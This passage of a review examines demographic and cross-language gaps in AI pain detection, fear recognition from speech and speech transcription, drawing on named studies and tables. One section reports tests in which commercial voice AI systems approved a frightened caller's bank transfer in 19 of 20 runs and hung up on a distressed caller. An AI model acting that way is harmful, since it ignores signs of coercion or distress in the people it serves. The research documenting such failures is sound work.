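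AUROC is a better measure for this comparison than average precision, another common measure, because it does not depend on the share of test images that show pain. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all possible thresholds. Average precision rises with the share of images that show pain, which in SynPain is 55% for old faces and 47% for young ones. A detector that guessed at random would therefore score about 0.55 on old faces and 0.47 on young ones. The model scored almost the same on both groups, 0.718 on old faces and 0.713 on young ones, so it improved on chance by less for old faces.

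The cause of the gap is less clear. A shortage of old faces in the training data may not explain it, because the gap hardly changed when Taati and colleagues trained the same type of model from scratch on SynPain, where most faces are old. The AUROC was 0.755 for young faces and 0.692 for old ones. Training on old faces alone lowered the AUROC on other old faces to 0.643. Wrinkles may hide or imitate the movements of pain however much training the model has had. The image generator may also draw pain less clearly on old faces, in which case part of the gap comes from the images rather than the detector.

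This second possibility is hard to rule out because the faces in SynPain don't belong to people who were in pain. As with acted data, the labels record only the expression the researchers asked for. Two people who checked the images agreed with the intended expression 96% and 94% of the time, so the images look like pain to people. But the work on mental pictures of pain suggests that they may not resemble people who are actually in pain. The failure and AUROC figures are best treated as warnings about where to test detectors on real people, not as estimates of how often a detector would miss their pain.

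### Older adults and people with dementia

Tests on real older people have mostly examined a step before pain detection, the placing of landmarks (standard points on the jaw, brows, nose, eyes and mouth). Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven landmark-detection programs on frontal images of 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 care-home residents with dementia. They counted an image as a success if the average landmark error was within 5% of the diagonal of the face.

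All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia. The mean success rate was 80% for the healthy group and 64% for the dementia group, with gaps of 8 to 22 percentage points for individual programs. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than at the jaw and brows, and smaller for faces in profile. Dementia may not be the only cause, because the people with dementia were also older and lived in different surroundings. Among 95 people in the Regina dataset, those with dementia averaged 82.5 years old and the others 75.5.

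Less accurate location of facial landmarks in people with dementia does not necessarily make pain detection less accurate. Prkachin and Hammal report that, in its original evaluation, the pain model later tested by Taati and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.86 for real older adults with dementia and 0.85 for those without. The model compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person, which may help because permanent wrinkles and asymmetries appear in both images. People with dementia also tend to show stronger facial reactions to pain, which could make up for the less accurate landmarks. Prkachin and Hammal also describe a 2019 study in which existing action-unit detectors performed equally for people with and without dementia, possibly because they performed badly for everyone.

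The German heat study is one of the few to compare real pain expressions by age. Its younger group averaged 26 years and its older group 52. When FaceReader 7 detected a movement, the human coders agreed less often for the older faces (p = 0.022). Recall did not differ significantly. The clearest effect of age was therefore more false detections, although a moderate difference in recall could easily have gone undetected with only 20 people in each group. Lautenbacher and colleagues had expected a larger effect and suggest that the gap might widen in very old people. The oldest participant was 65, so the results cannot be applied to an 84-year-old.

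Gomutbutra and colleagues studied people more like those a care robot would meet. They used a smartphone to film 255 older patients with chronic pain in Thailand for ten seconds each. They then measured facial movement with the free program OpenFace and trained models to classify the pain as mild, moderate or severe. The best model was right 58% of the time. It often underrated pain, classing 46 of 99 moderate cases as mild in one set of results.

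Most of the labels were the patients' own ratings, which makes this a stricter test than reproducing a coder's score. The software's PSPI scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with those ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The type of pain probably explains some of this weakness. A person who has had back pain for years may not grimace when someone switches on a camera, whereas a robot that pulls a stiff arm causes sudden pain that is more likely to show. Gomutbutra and colleagues suspect that Thai norms of restraint matter too, but they had no comparison group from another country. Their result is evidence that the method worked poorly for these patients, but it doesn't show whether the method works worse for Thais than for others.

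### Men and women

Green and colleagues trained four types of model on the UNBC-McMaster dataset and published the errors for each gender. All four missed men's pain about twice as often as women's. The most accurate model, a vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image as a series of patches), missed 5.2% of the frames showing pain for men and 2.6% for women. A more traditional neural network missed 14.5% for men and 6.5% for women.

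False alarms, by contrast, were more common for women in all four models. The vision transformer wrongly detected pain in 2.0% of women's pain-free frames and 1.3% of men's. The models thus seem to have been more likely to classify a woman's face as pained, whether or not she was in pain. The training data may have contributed to this, because more of the pained frames came from women, and the artificial pain images added to balance the classes increased the women's share further. A lower threshold for men would detect more of their pain but also produce more false alarms.

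SynPain suggests that thresholds don't fully explain the gap between men and women. The pain model's AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold, was 0.670 for men and 0.749 for women. Both tests found that software detects women's pain better, though one included only 25 people and the other used no real people. In medicine, the better-known concern is that people underrate women's pain, and an audit designed to find only that bias would have missed this one.

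### Infants and children

According to Prkachin and Hammal, the facial movements of pain are broadly similar from birth to old age. But a newborn's face has different proportions from an adult's and often has a tube or tape across it. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* reports that face detectors trained on adults perform poorly in neonatal intensive care because of these features, the lighting and the angle of the head. A detector built for newborns did better. As with FaceReader, the problem arises before the software judges the expression.

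Accuracy improves when developers train models on infants. The IFEPI dataset has 25,000 images of spontaneous expressions from 120 infants, sorted into four levels of pain, and the best models classify about 95% of its test images correctly. Another dataset, FENP, separates crying from pain, which is useful for a machine that must tell a hungry baby from an injured one. *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age* describes a phone application, based on a scale that nurses use, that identified the presence of pain correctly in 82% of cases.

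Prkachin and Hammal describe a study of older children, aged 5 to 15, who were being treated for appendicitis. Automatically detected action units predicted their pain with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.94. The review *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* also assesses such tools favourably for patients from 18 hours to 18 years old. These findings show that software can work for young patients when its makers plan for them, but because the figures are averages over whole samples, they do not show that it works equally well for infants of every ethnic group.

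### General vision-language models

A robot's designers could skip the separate pain detector and ask a general vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, whether the person on camera is in pain. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested how eight such models, including GPT-5.2, answer questions about hiring, law enforcement and health from a face alone. The 1,505 photographs show real adults aged 25 to 65 from several ethnic groups. Many of the questions can't be answered from the picture, and for these *FairLens* counts only "Cannot tell" as correct.

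On average, the models gave sound answers to 56.5% of the health questions, but Llama-3.2-Vision did so for only 4.4%. Across all three subjects, it made an unsupported judgement on 99% of the questions that could not be answered from a face. This rate differed by only 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups, so the model would have scored very highly on a test of equal treatment alone.

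*FairLens* tests whether models make unsupported guesses, not whether they detect real pain. Khazaie and colleagues treat pain as something that nobody should infer from a face alone. That is sensible for an ordinary portrait, but a care robot needs to respond when someone grimaces as it moves their arm. A model trained to answer "Cannot tell" about every face would do well on this benchmark but could not detect pain. A fair test for robots would need recordings of people from each group, both in pain and not in pain, and would need to count how often the model misses pain and how often it reports pain that isn't there.

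### Retraining and synthetic data

Adding suitable training examples helps, but it often improves performance for all groups without closing the gap between them. Asgarian and colleagues retrained several facial landmark programs on images of older people with and without dementia, then tested them on people who were not in the training images. Accuracy rose significantly for both groups, but the difference between them stayed large.

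Taati and colleagues added artificial older faces from SynPain to about 226,000 real training images, then tested the pain detection model on real older adults from the Regina dataset.

| Training data | AUROC, dementia | AUROC, no dementia | Average precision, dementia | Average precision, no dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| Real images and SynPain | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.419 | 0.319 |

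Average precision over both groups rose from 0.345 to 0.369, a statistically significant gain. Overall AUROC barely changed (0.775 to 0.778), and it fell slightly for people with dementia. The added faces may reduce false alarms a little, but these results are weak evidence that the model misses less pain in the patients least able to report it. It is also impossible to tell from the Regina data whether the extra ethnic variety helped anyone.

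Another remedy is to compare each person with their own neutral face, which adjusts to the individual rather than to a group. This requires a picture of the person at rest and free of pain, which may be hard to get from someone in constant pain. Researchers have tried the pain model that works this way in real time on 65 cognitively healthy older adults, and at the time of the SynPain study they were evaluating it in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan.

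## Tests of fear detection from speech in different languages

A robot's microphone may still pick up a frightened voice when a face is out of its camera's view. Researchers have tested speech emotion recognition in about a dozen languages, and in nearly all of them the software missed most instances of fear. Scores differed widely between languages, but the recordings also differed, and few studies can separate the effect of the language from that of the recordings. All the tests used recordings or simulated calls, and none involved a robot.

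### From sound to an emotion label

Speech emotion recognition starts from properties of the voice, mainly pitch, loudness and timing. Frightened people tend to speak at a higher pitch, louder and faster than calm people, but so do angry and excited people. These properties therefore distinguish agitated speech from calm speech more easily than fear from anger.

Early recognisers calculated acoustic properties of speech with fixed formulas and passed them to a general-purpose classifier. Later ones learn from labelled examples which patterns matter. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021) describes a typical one. The program measures the sound's energy at each frequency in windows of 25 milliseconds, which gives a picture of the sound over time. One neural network searches this picture for local patterns, and a second combines the patterns over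 three seconds. A last layer then scores each emotion, and the program uses the one with the highest score as the label.

Many current recognisers build on a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. WavLM Large, for instance, was trained on over 94,000 hours. Audio-language models join an audio network to a language model, so a user can ask which emotion a clip expresses.

A recogniser trained on speech in one language can make mistakes in another. In Mandarin, "mā" with a high, level pitch means "mother", while "mǎ" with a dipping pitch means "horse". A recogniser trained on English could mistake the pitch of a word for the mood of the speaker. Emotions may also change the voice differently across languages. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the highest average pitch in happy speech for Chinese, but in angry speech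 for German and English. However, one male actor supplied all the German recordings, so his habits may explain part of the difference.

The effect of tone is clearer in a related task, detecting which words a speaker emphasises. Wei, Aneja and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?*, trained detectors on one language and tested them on others. Accuracy dropped little between Romance languages but substantially between Chinese and the Romance and Germanic languages. Even detectors trained on Chinese did worse than those for other languages, perhaps because Mandarin uses pitch for both emphasis and word meaning. Native listeners also agreed with each other least about Chinese, so the labels may explain part of the lower accuracy.

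Information about words can be an obstacle as well as pitch. Geng and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks also encode which words a recording contains. This helps in the language the network was trained on but may be useless or misleading in another.

### Fear in twelve languages

The broadest test of fear detection comes from Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. They played emotional speech in 12 languages to four open models and asked each model to choose between anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. The order of the options changed from clip to clip, so a model could not score well by favouring one answer letter. Guessing would identify 20% of the fear clips. The table shows the share each model identified.

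| Language | Fear clips | Audio Flamingo 3 | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 122 | 57% | 35% | 11% | 0% |
| French | 144 | 48% | 53% | 5% | 3% |
| Persian | 38 | 45% | 55% | 8% | 0% |
| Amharic | 150 | 24% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Italian | 150 | 23% | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Mandarin | 150 | 17% | 14% | 25% | 1% |
| Bengali | 150 | 17% | 40% | 3% | 1% |
| English | 150 | 11% | 9% | 13% | 1% |
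| Moroccan Arabic | 150 | 9% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Russian | 150 | 4% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Polish | 150 | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Urdu | 150 | 3% | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Average | | 22% | 25% | 7% | 1% |

Recall was highest for German, at 57%, so even there more than two in five clips of frightened speech went unrecognised. The figures don't include a false alarm rate.

MiniCPM-o-4.5 nearly always answered "neutral", so it correctly labelled 99% of the neutral clips but under 1% of the fear clips. Its average accuracy over all five emotions was 30%, slightly above Qwen2.5-Omni's 29%, so the average alone does not show that it almost never recognised fear.

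Failing to recognize fear may be less dangerous when the model mistakes it for anger. Audio Flamingo 3 identified 86% of the angry Urdu clips but only 3% of the frightened ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models confuse fear with anger because the two sound alike. If so, a robot that slowed down for either emotion would still respond to many of the frightened speakers. The published scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how many frightened clips the model labeled as angry.

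### One corpus per language

The models recognized fear better in the German clips than in the English ones, but readers can't tell from the table whether language caused the gap, because Zhao and colleagues used a single corpus (collection of recordings) for each language. The German clips are of actors portraying emotions, while the English ones are natural speech from podcasts. Audio Flamingo 3 also identified 100% of the angry German clips and 99% of the neutral ones, which suggests that the German recordings are easy in general. Differences in acting, microphones or speakers could also explain the gap.

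The Italian clips are also simulated, yet Audio Flamingo 3 found fear in only 23% of them, so acting alone does not explain the pattern. The order of the languages also changes with the model. Kimi-Audio did best on Persian and Qwen2.5-Omni on Mandarin. The Persian figures are based on only 38 clips, so their margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

English and Mandarin allow the fairest comparison because Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, describe the two corpora as intentionally similar, with spontaneous speech from online sources and the same labelling procedure. English had no visible advantage in this comparison. Three of the four models identified more fear in Mandarin, and the fourth scored the same on both, though only Qwen2.5-Omni's gap (25% in Mandarin against 13% in English) is too large to attribute easily to chance.

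A model may also do well on a corpus because its training included the same recordings. *CAMEO* (Christop and Czajka, 2025) combined 13 public corpora in eight languages and tested four older models on them. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.80 on one popular English corpus but 0.34 on English as a whole, and Christop and Czajka suspect that its training data included the popular corpus. The German corpus in the 12-language test is also old and widely used, so its scores may be inflated for the same reason. Fear was also hard to detect in *CAMEO*, where the four models averaged an F1 of 0.10 for fear and 0.27 for sadness.

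Researchers could separate the effects of language and recording style by testing acted and spontaneous speech in the same language, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Until someone does this for fear, a low score suggests that a model is unreliable on similar recordings, but a high score on acted speech is only weak evidence that it will detect fear in spontaneous speech.

### Shared and language-specific neurons

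Zhao and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out whether they process emotion in the same way in every language. They recorded how often each artificial neuron was active while a model correctly identified an emotion, and then split that activity into parts:

activity = baseline + effect of the language + shared effect of the emotion + language-specific effect of the emotion + noise

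As a simplified example, suppose fear raises a neuron's activity by 12 percentage points in German and 4 in Polish. The shared effect is the average, 8 points, and each language deviates from it by 4 points. The researchers compare the squares of these numbers, 64 and 16, so the shared effect would account for 64 / (64 + 16), or 80%, of the total.

The real shares were much lower among the neurons that responded most selectively to emotion, at 59% for MiniCPM-o-4.5, 52% for Kimi-Audio, 43% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 30% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Much of what these models use to recognise emotion therefore differs between languages, or at least between corpora. The similarity between patterns of neuron activity depended at least as much on whether the recordings were acted or natural as on how closely the languages are related.

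Averaged over the four models, languages shared 50% of the neurons for fear, compared with 43% for anger, 43% for sadness and 41% for happiness. This does not support the idea that fear scores badly because each language expresses it in its own way. Zhao and colleagues instead link the low scores to models rarely answering "fear" and to the similar sound of anger.

MiniCPM-o-4.5 raised the average for fear with a figure of 72%, based on only 36 correctly identified clips. Without that model, the average for fear falls to 42%, against 39% or 40% for the other three emotions. The result counts against the idea that fear is less universal, but the analysis covers only clips that the models identified correctly. It therefore can't rule out that the models missed some fear because it sounds different in one language.

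### Training in the listener's own language

If much of what a model learns is specific to a language, training it on that language should help. Geng and colleagues tested this with two networks, one pretrained on Chinese speech and one on German. They then trained both on labelled clips to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, but not fear. Six Chinese and six German listeners, none of whom had learned the other language, took a similar test. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time.

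| Network or listeners | Own language | Other language | Other language after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese network | 91.4% | 62.8% | 98.5% |
| German network | 98.9% | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% | |
| German listeners | 91.7% | 82.6% | |

The networks lost 29 and 47 percentage points in the unfamiliar language, while the human listeners lost only 6 and 9. Training on 1,600 labelled clips in the new language recovered most or all of the loss. The near-perfect German scores are less impressive because the networks were tested on the same actor they were trained on.

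Halmai and Gosztolya asked how much speech in a new language a developer needs to adapt an existing model. They trained WavLM on about 100 hours of English podcasts, adapted it with 1 to 20 hours of Mandarin, and compared it with a version trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. Their models estimated arousal (how agitated a speaker sounds), valence (how positive or negative) and dominance (how much in control), rather than choosing between named emotions.

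For arousal, two hours of Mandarin were enough to match the 100-hour model, and ten hours gave a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, slightly better than the 100-hour model's 0.61. Valence needed 20 hours, and the correlation was still only 0.36. Fear combines high arousal with negative valence, so a robot could learn from a few hours of speech to notice that a Mandarin speaker is agitated, but it would often fail to tell fear from delight.

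Recordings of spontaneous fear are also scarce. They make up fewer than 2% of the clips in the Mandarin corpus, so ten hours would contain perhaps 60 to 80 examples. Developers who work with text can create more examples of a rare emotion by translating the ones they have. Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2025), in *UWB at WASSA-2024 Shared Task 2*, trained a language model on English tweets and tested it on tweets in five languages. When they added machine translations of the training tweets, its score for fear rose from 0.29 to 0.52, although the test included only 77 fearful tweets. This result does not carry over directly to speech, because a translated tweet can keep its label when the words carry the emotion, but translating a recording replaces the voice that a speech recogniser needs to learn from.

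Zhao and colleagues tried a remedy that does not require retraining the model. They chose neurons that responded to an emotion across eight languages and amplified them by 50% while the model processed speech. This improved recognition of that emotion by 3 to 7 percentage points more than amplifying the neurons for other emotions did. The benefit extended to languages not used to choose the neurons, but it was weaker and less consistent for fear than for anger, happiness or sadness.

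### Emergency calls and clinics

People who call an ambulance are often afraid, so emergency calls are well suited to studying spontaneous fear. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained and tested the same type of neural network once on improvised scenes by ten American actors and once on recordings of 485 callers to a French emergency medical centre. Average recall over four emotions was 63% for the actors and 45.6% for the callers.

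Many differences besides realism contributed to this drop. The calls were in French, over the telephone, and the average clip lasted 1.7 seconds instead of 4.4. The callers' set also included fear, where the actors' set had sadness. When the researchers reduced both tests to anger and neutral speech, the gap shrank from 17 points to 4 (81.1% against 76.9%). A network trained on the actors and tested on the callers scored only 61.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who trains a product on acted speech and installs it in a hospital is in the same situation, although in this test the language changed as well.

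The labels for the calls included pain as a separate category, but the researchers kept only the four most common categories, which did not include pain. They also excluded callers who sounded neutral throughout, so the test did not measure how often the network would raise a false alarm about a calm person.

The network did better when fear and anger were combined into one negative category, separating negative from neutral speech with an average recall of 77.5%. *Fine-grained Speech Sentiment Analysis in Chinese Psychological Support Hotlines* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in calls from 105 people. The best model had an F1 of 0.77 for detecting any negative emotion but 0.42 for sorting it into 11 types. Knowing only that speech is negative may be enough for a robot to decide to pause, but not to decide what to do next.

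Later work describes the difficulties of real speech in more detail. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) returns to the French calls and lists regional and foreign accents, colds, alcohol and medication among the things that alter callers' voices. It also examines how emotion in one turn of a call relates to emotion in the next, which could help when a clip lasts barely a second. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tests open-source emotion recognisers on clinic conversations, where emotions are subtle, background noise is constant and most speech is neutral. It also notes that patients and their families seldom state their distress openly.

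Studies have often used easier data than their stated purposes call for. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) compares the uses that studies cite as motivation with the data they tested. In 2009, for example, Yun and Yoo named call screening as a use but tested on acted German speech. A 2020 study cited healthcare and call screening, but its list of emotions did not include fear.

### Voice systems that detect fear but ignore it

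Recognising fear is of little use if the system ignores it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems that take in speech and reply aloud: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In one test, each system played a bank employee checking an $8,400 transfer. The caller approved the transfer and said it was fine, either calmly or in a frightened voice that could mean someone was forcing them. The systems approved the frightened caller's transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

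Three of the four systems could detect the fear. When played the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded frightened, they usually answered yes for the frightened version and less often for the calm one. The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, answered yes every time for both versions, so it had perfect recall but could not tell them apart. A language model that received only the transcript never answered yes.

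Instructions helped in some cases. When the systems were told not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the voice suggested pressure, they referred 15 of 20 frightened calls to other staff and still approved 16 of 20 calm ones. A milder instruction to pay attention to the caller's voice led GPT Realtime 2 to refer frightened and calm callers equally often. In another test, the systems played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that everything was fine. They ended the call in all 20 runs without extra instructions, and kept the line open in only one of 40 runs with extra instructions.

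The voices were synthetic and spoke only English, and each emotion had one opening clip. The results therefore show that this failure can occur, but not how often it would occur with real callers or in other languages. A written log would not show the failure, because a frightened "it's fine" and a calm one contain the same words. Many robots cannot avoid it. The arm that stops for "meomchwo", for example, works from a transcript, which omits tone of voice.

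## Tests of speech recognition on dialects, children, older adults and distressed speakers

When a robot works from a transcript and the speech recogniser transcribes a complaint of pain wrongly, the complaint never reaches the software that decides what the robot does. Researchers have found higher error rates for some dialects and accents, for young children, for people with dementia, and for people who are shouting or far from the microphone. Their tests compared transcripts with what people said, but none examined how a robot moved in response to a transcript.

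### Losing the one word that matters

In another invented example, a woman tells a care robot, "Thank you, that's lovely, but my left hip hurts now so please do not turn me over on that side." The recogniser drops "not" and gets the other 19 words right. Its word error rate is 5%, roughly what good systems achieve on standard tests, but the transcript reads as a request to turn her onto the hip that hurts.

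Speech recognisers can reverse a speaker's meaning. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on difficult recordings of real speech, and one transcribed "no I can" as "no I can't". The researchers therefore also calculated a hallucination rate, which measures how often a transcript departs from the speaker's meaning. When Chinese speakers mixed in another language, one commercial system had an error rate of 34% but a hallucination rate of 68%.

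Utterances of fewer than six words, such as "stop", were especially hard, with error rates in English ranging from 39% to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, although its average on clean, read sentences in four languages was 3.8%. The rates are high partly because one wrong word in a one-word utterance counts as a 100% error rate. But hallucination rates were also high, at 21% to 39%. Tay and colleagues suggest that a short clip gives the recogniser little sound, so it fills in a plausible phrase. Human listeners made errors on only 4.7% of the benchmark as a whole, so the speech was intelligible.

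### The gap between Black and White Americans

The best-known measurement of unequal transcription is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans, matching the recordings by age, gender and length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, the systems failed on 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of White speakers.

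Dialect explains at least part of the gap in error rates between Black and White speakers. The researchers counted features of African American English in a sample of the clips and found more errors in clips that had more of them. Black speakers in Rochester used the fewest of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for White speakers in Sacramento. Pronunciation seemed to matter more than vocabulary or grammar, because the gap was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases.

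Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, separated the effects of two features of the dialect, the shortening of final consonant clusters ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She happy"). They tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Omitting the verb raised the error rate across the whole utterance. Shortening a cluster mostly caused errors in the shortened word itself, and its effect on the overall error rate was statistically significant in only one system.

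Word error rates can understate the harm from shortened consonant clusters. "Chest" and "hand" both end in a cluster, and a complaint of pain is much less useful without the body part. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

### Accents and dialects in newer systems

Newer recognisers have not reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent with the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets.

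Some newer models were much worse than earlier ones for some speakers. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers of English with a Nkore accent was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS, which was built to cover many more languages, than with the version of OpenAI's Whisper released before it. A robot maker who switched from Whisper to MMS to support more languages could have made the robot useless to these speakers. The models' developers might not have noticed the problem, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accents.

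Native speakers can also be at a disadvantage. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on spontaneous English from YouTube. The lowest error rate any system achieved was 7% for Indian English, 11% to 15% for Filipino, Singaporean, Chinese and Japanese English, and 24% for Scottish English. The videos differ in more than accent, so noise or subject matter may explain some of the gap.

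A product that supports a language may still fail for many of that language's speakers. The speech recognition model Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 19% for Arabic from Syria and 92% for Arabic from Morocco. Standard tests can understate such failures. For Egyptian Arabic, its error rate was 11% on sentences read aloud in a widely used benchmark, but 70% on spontaneous speech that Tu and colleagues collected.

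### Children

Young children have higher voices than adults and pronounce words less consistently. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025) compared how well models recognized speech across age groups. Some models had no special training on children's speech, some were trained on it from the start, and others were fine-tuned, meaning that developers trained an existing model further on new examples.

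| Model | Ages 4–7 | Ages 8–10 | Ages 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, not fine-tuned | 43.9% | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| OWSM, fine-tuned on children's speech | 9.0% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| Model trained only on children's speech, with extra weight on the youngest and oldest groups | 7.8% | 10.0% | 2.3% |

Whisper's result for ages 8 to 10 is probably too favourable. Much of the speech for that age group comes from the MyST collection, and the researchers removed any MyST recording in which Whisper had got more than half the words wrong in an earlier test. They also removed utterances of fewer than three words, which would exclude "ow" and "stop it". *KIRA* (2026), which describes a reading test for children, reports an error rate of 38% for Whisper Large v3 on MyST. A different recogniser reached 14% without fine-tuning and 9% with it, so the choice of model matters as well as the training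 data.

Children's speech is even harder to recognise in recordings from ordinary homes. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates of 21% to 111% for children's speech recorded by head-worn cameras in American homes, with the worst results for the youngest. A rate can exceed 100% when the recogniser adds words that nobody said. Developers cannot avoid the problem by testing on artificial voices. When Tay and colleagues had software read the children's sentences aloud in a childlike voice, Whisper's error rate was 3.7%, compared with 21.7% for the real children.

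### Older adults and people with speech impairments

Older age alone does not always lead to high error rates. In the tests by Tay and colleagues, all seven systems had error rates below 3% for English speakers aged 50 and over. For older Chinese speakers the rates were 19% to 53%, but those recordings came from conversations with very old people, so the two groups differ in more than language.

Age seems to matter more among the very old. *WildElder* (2025) reports that a recogniser fine-tuned on older Chinese speakers had a fairly stable error rate from age 70 to 85, after which the rate rose markedly and peaked between 90 and 95. The recogniser also made more errors on men's speech (about 17% of characters) than on women's (10%).

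Uneven samples can also make an age gap appear where none exists. In one dataset, people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate of any age group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) attributes this to a poorly balanced sample, since there is no obvious reason for people of that age to be harder to transcribe.

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. After adjustment for age and other differences, error rates were about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. This gap was smaller with the larger model. People with mild cognitive impairment had no more errors than those with normal cognition. Quieter speech and less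 steady voices predicted errors.

The real gap may be wider. Cohn and colleagues left out four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the sentences. The other participants read from a script, so the test did not include the hesitations of a person with dementia trying to explain where it hurts.

Dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the muscles used for speech, raises error rates further. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that commercial systems may be adequate for mild cases but make steadily more errors as severity increases. The test excluded single-word commands, which people who find speaking difficult might well rely on.

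*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) found that general multilingual models recognized the speech of older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot better than models fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers did. Specialized training therefore does not always help, and developers need to test both kinds of model on the people who will use the machine.

### Jamaican Patois and the value of more data

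Jamaican Patois is a creole related to English, and recognisers built for English perform very badly on it. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, transcribed about 42 hours of songs by hand. Whisper Large, without fine-tuning, had a word error rate of 89%, compared with about 5% for standard English. The smaller Whisper Medium reached 30% after fine-tuning on 40 hours of the songs. Instruments and singing probably account for some of the errors, so the figures may not hold for ordinary speech.

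The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on 20, 35 and 40 hours and fitted a formula to the results:

WER = 158.06 × M^-0.255 × D^-0.269

WER is the word error rate as a fraction, M is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of hours of training audio. For Whisper Medium, with 769 million parameters and 40 hours, the formula gives 0.32, close to the measured 0.30.

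Doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17% (2^-0.269 ≈ 0.83), and doubling the size of the model cuts it by about 16%. To halve the error rate with more data, developers would need about 13 times as much (2^(1/0.269)). If they started with 40 hours of transcribed Patois, they would need more than 500. To get from a 30% error rate to the 5% typical of standard English, they would need roughly 31,000 hours.

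Such long extrapolations are unreliable because the formula is based on only 12 results over a twofold range of data. Even within that range, doubling the data from 20 to 40 hours produced cuts that varied from 11% for the smallest model to 25% for Whisper Medium.

Results from other languages also vary. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports that Whisper's error rate for Luganda fell from 99% with one hour of training audio to 20% with 200 hours. This 79% cut is close to the 76% that the Patois exponent would predict. But the error rate for Ewe was still above 30% at 100 hours and had stopped improving. Collecting more recordings is a sensible first step for a neglected language, but nobody can predict how far it will lower the error rate.

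### Shouting, distance and emotion

People in trouble often shout, sometimes from another room. Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *BERSting at the Screams*, built the BERSt benchmark to test recognisers on such speech. They asked 98 actors to speak, shout and scream English phrases at home, with a phone in 19 positions, from beside the face to behind a wall. The actors portrayed seven emotional states, including neutral. The table gives word error rates for the best and worst of the five recognisers.

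| Condition | Whisper turbo | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not shouted | 23.3% | 61.6% |
| Shouted | 37.4% | 94.8% |
| Phone near the body | 22.4% | 65.3% |
| 1–2 metres away | 26.8% | 73.3% |
| Other side of the room | 32.1% | 85.4% |
| Outside the room | 45.3% | 92.9% |
| Neutral | 22.3% | 70.3% |
| Disgust | 23.3% | 68.7% |
| Anger | 26.0% | 75.5% |
| Joy | 30.2% | 79.3% |
| Surprise | 32.9% | 81.8% |
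| Fear | 34.1% | 82.6% |
| Sadness | 39.1% | 74.2% |

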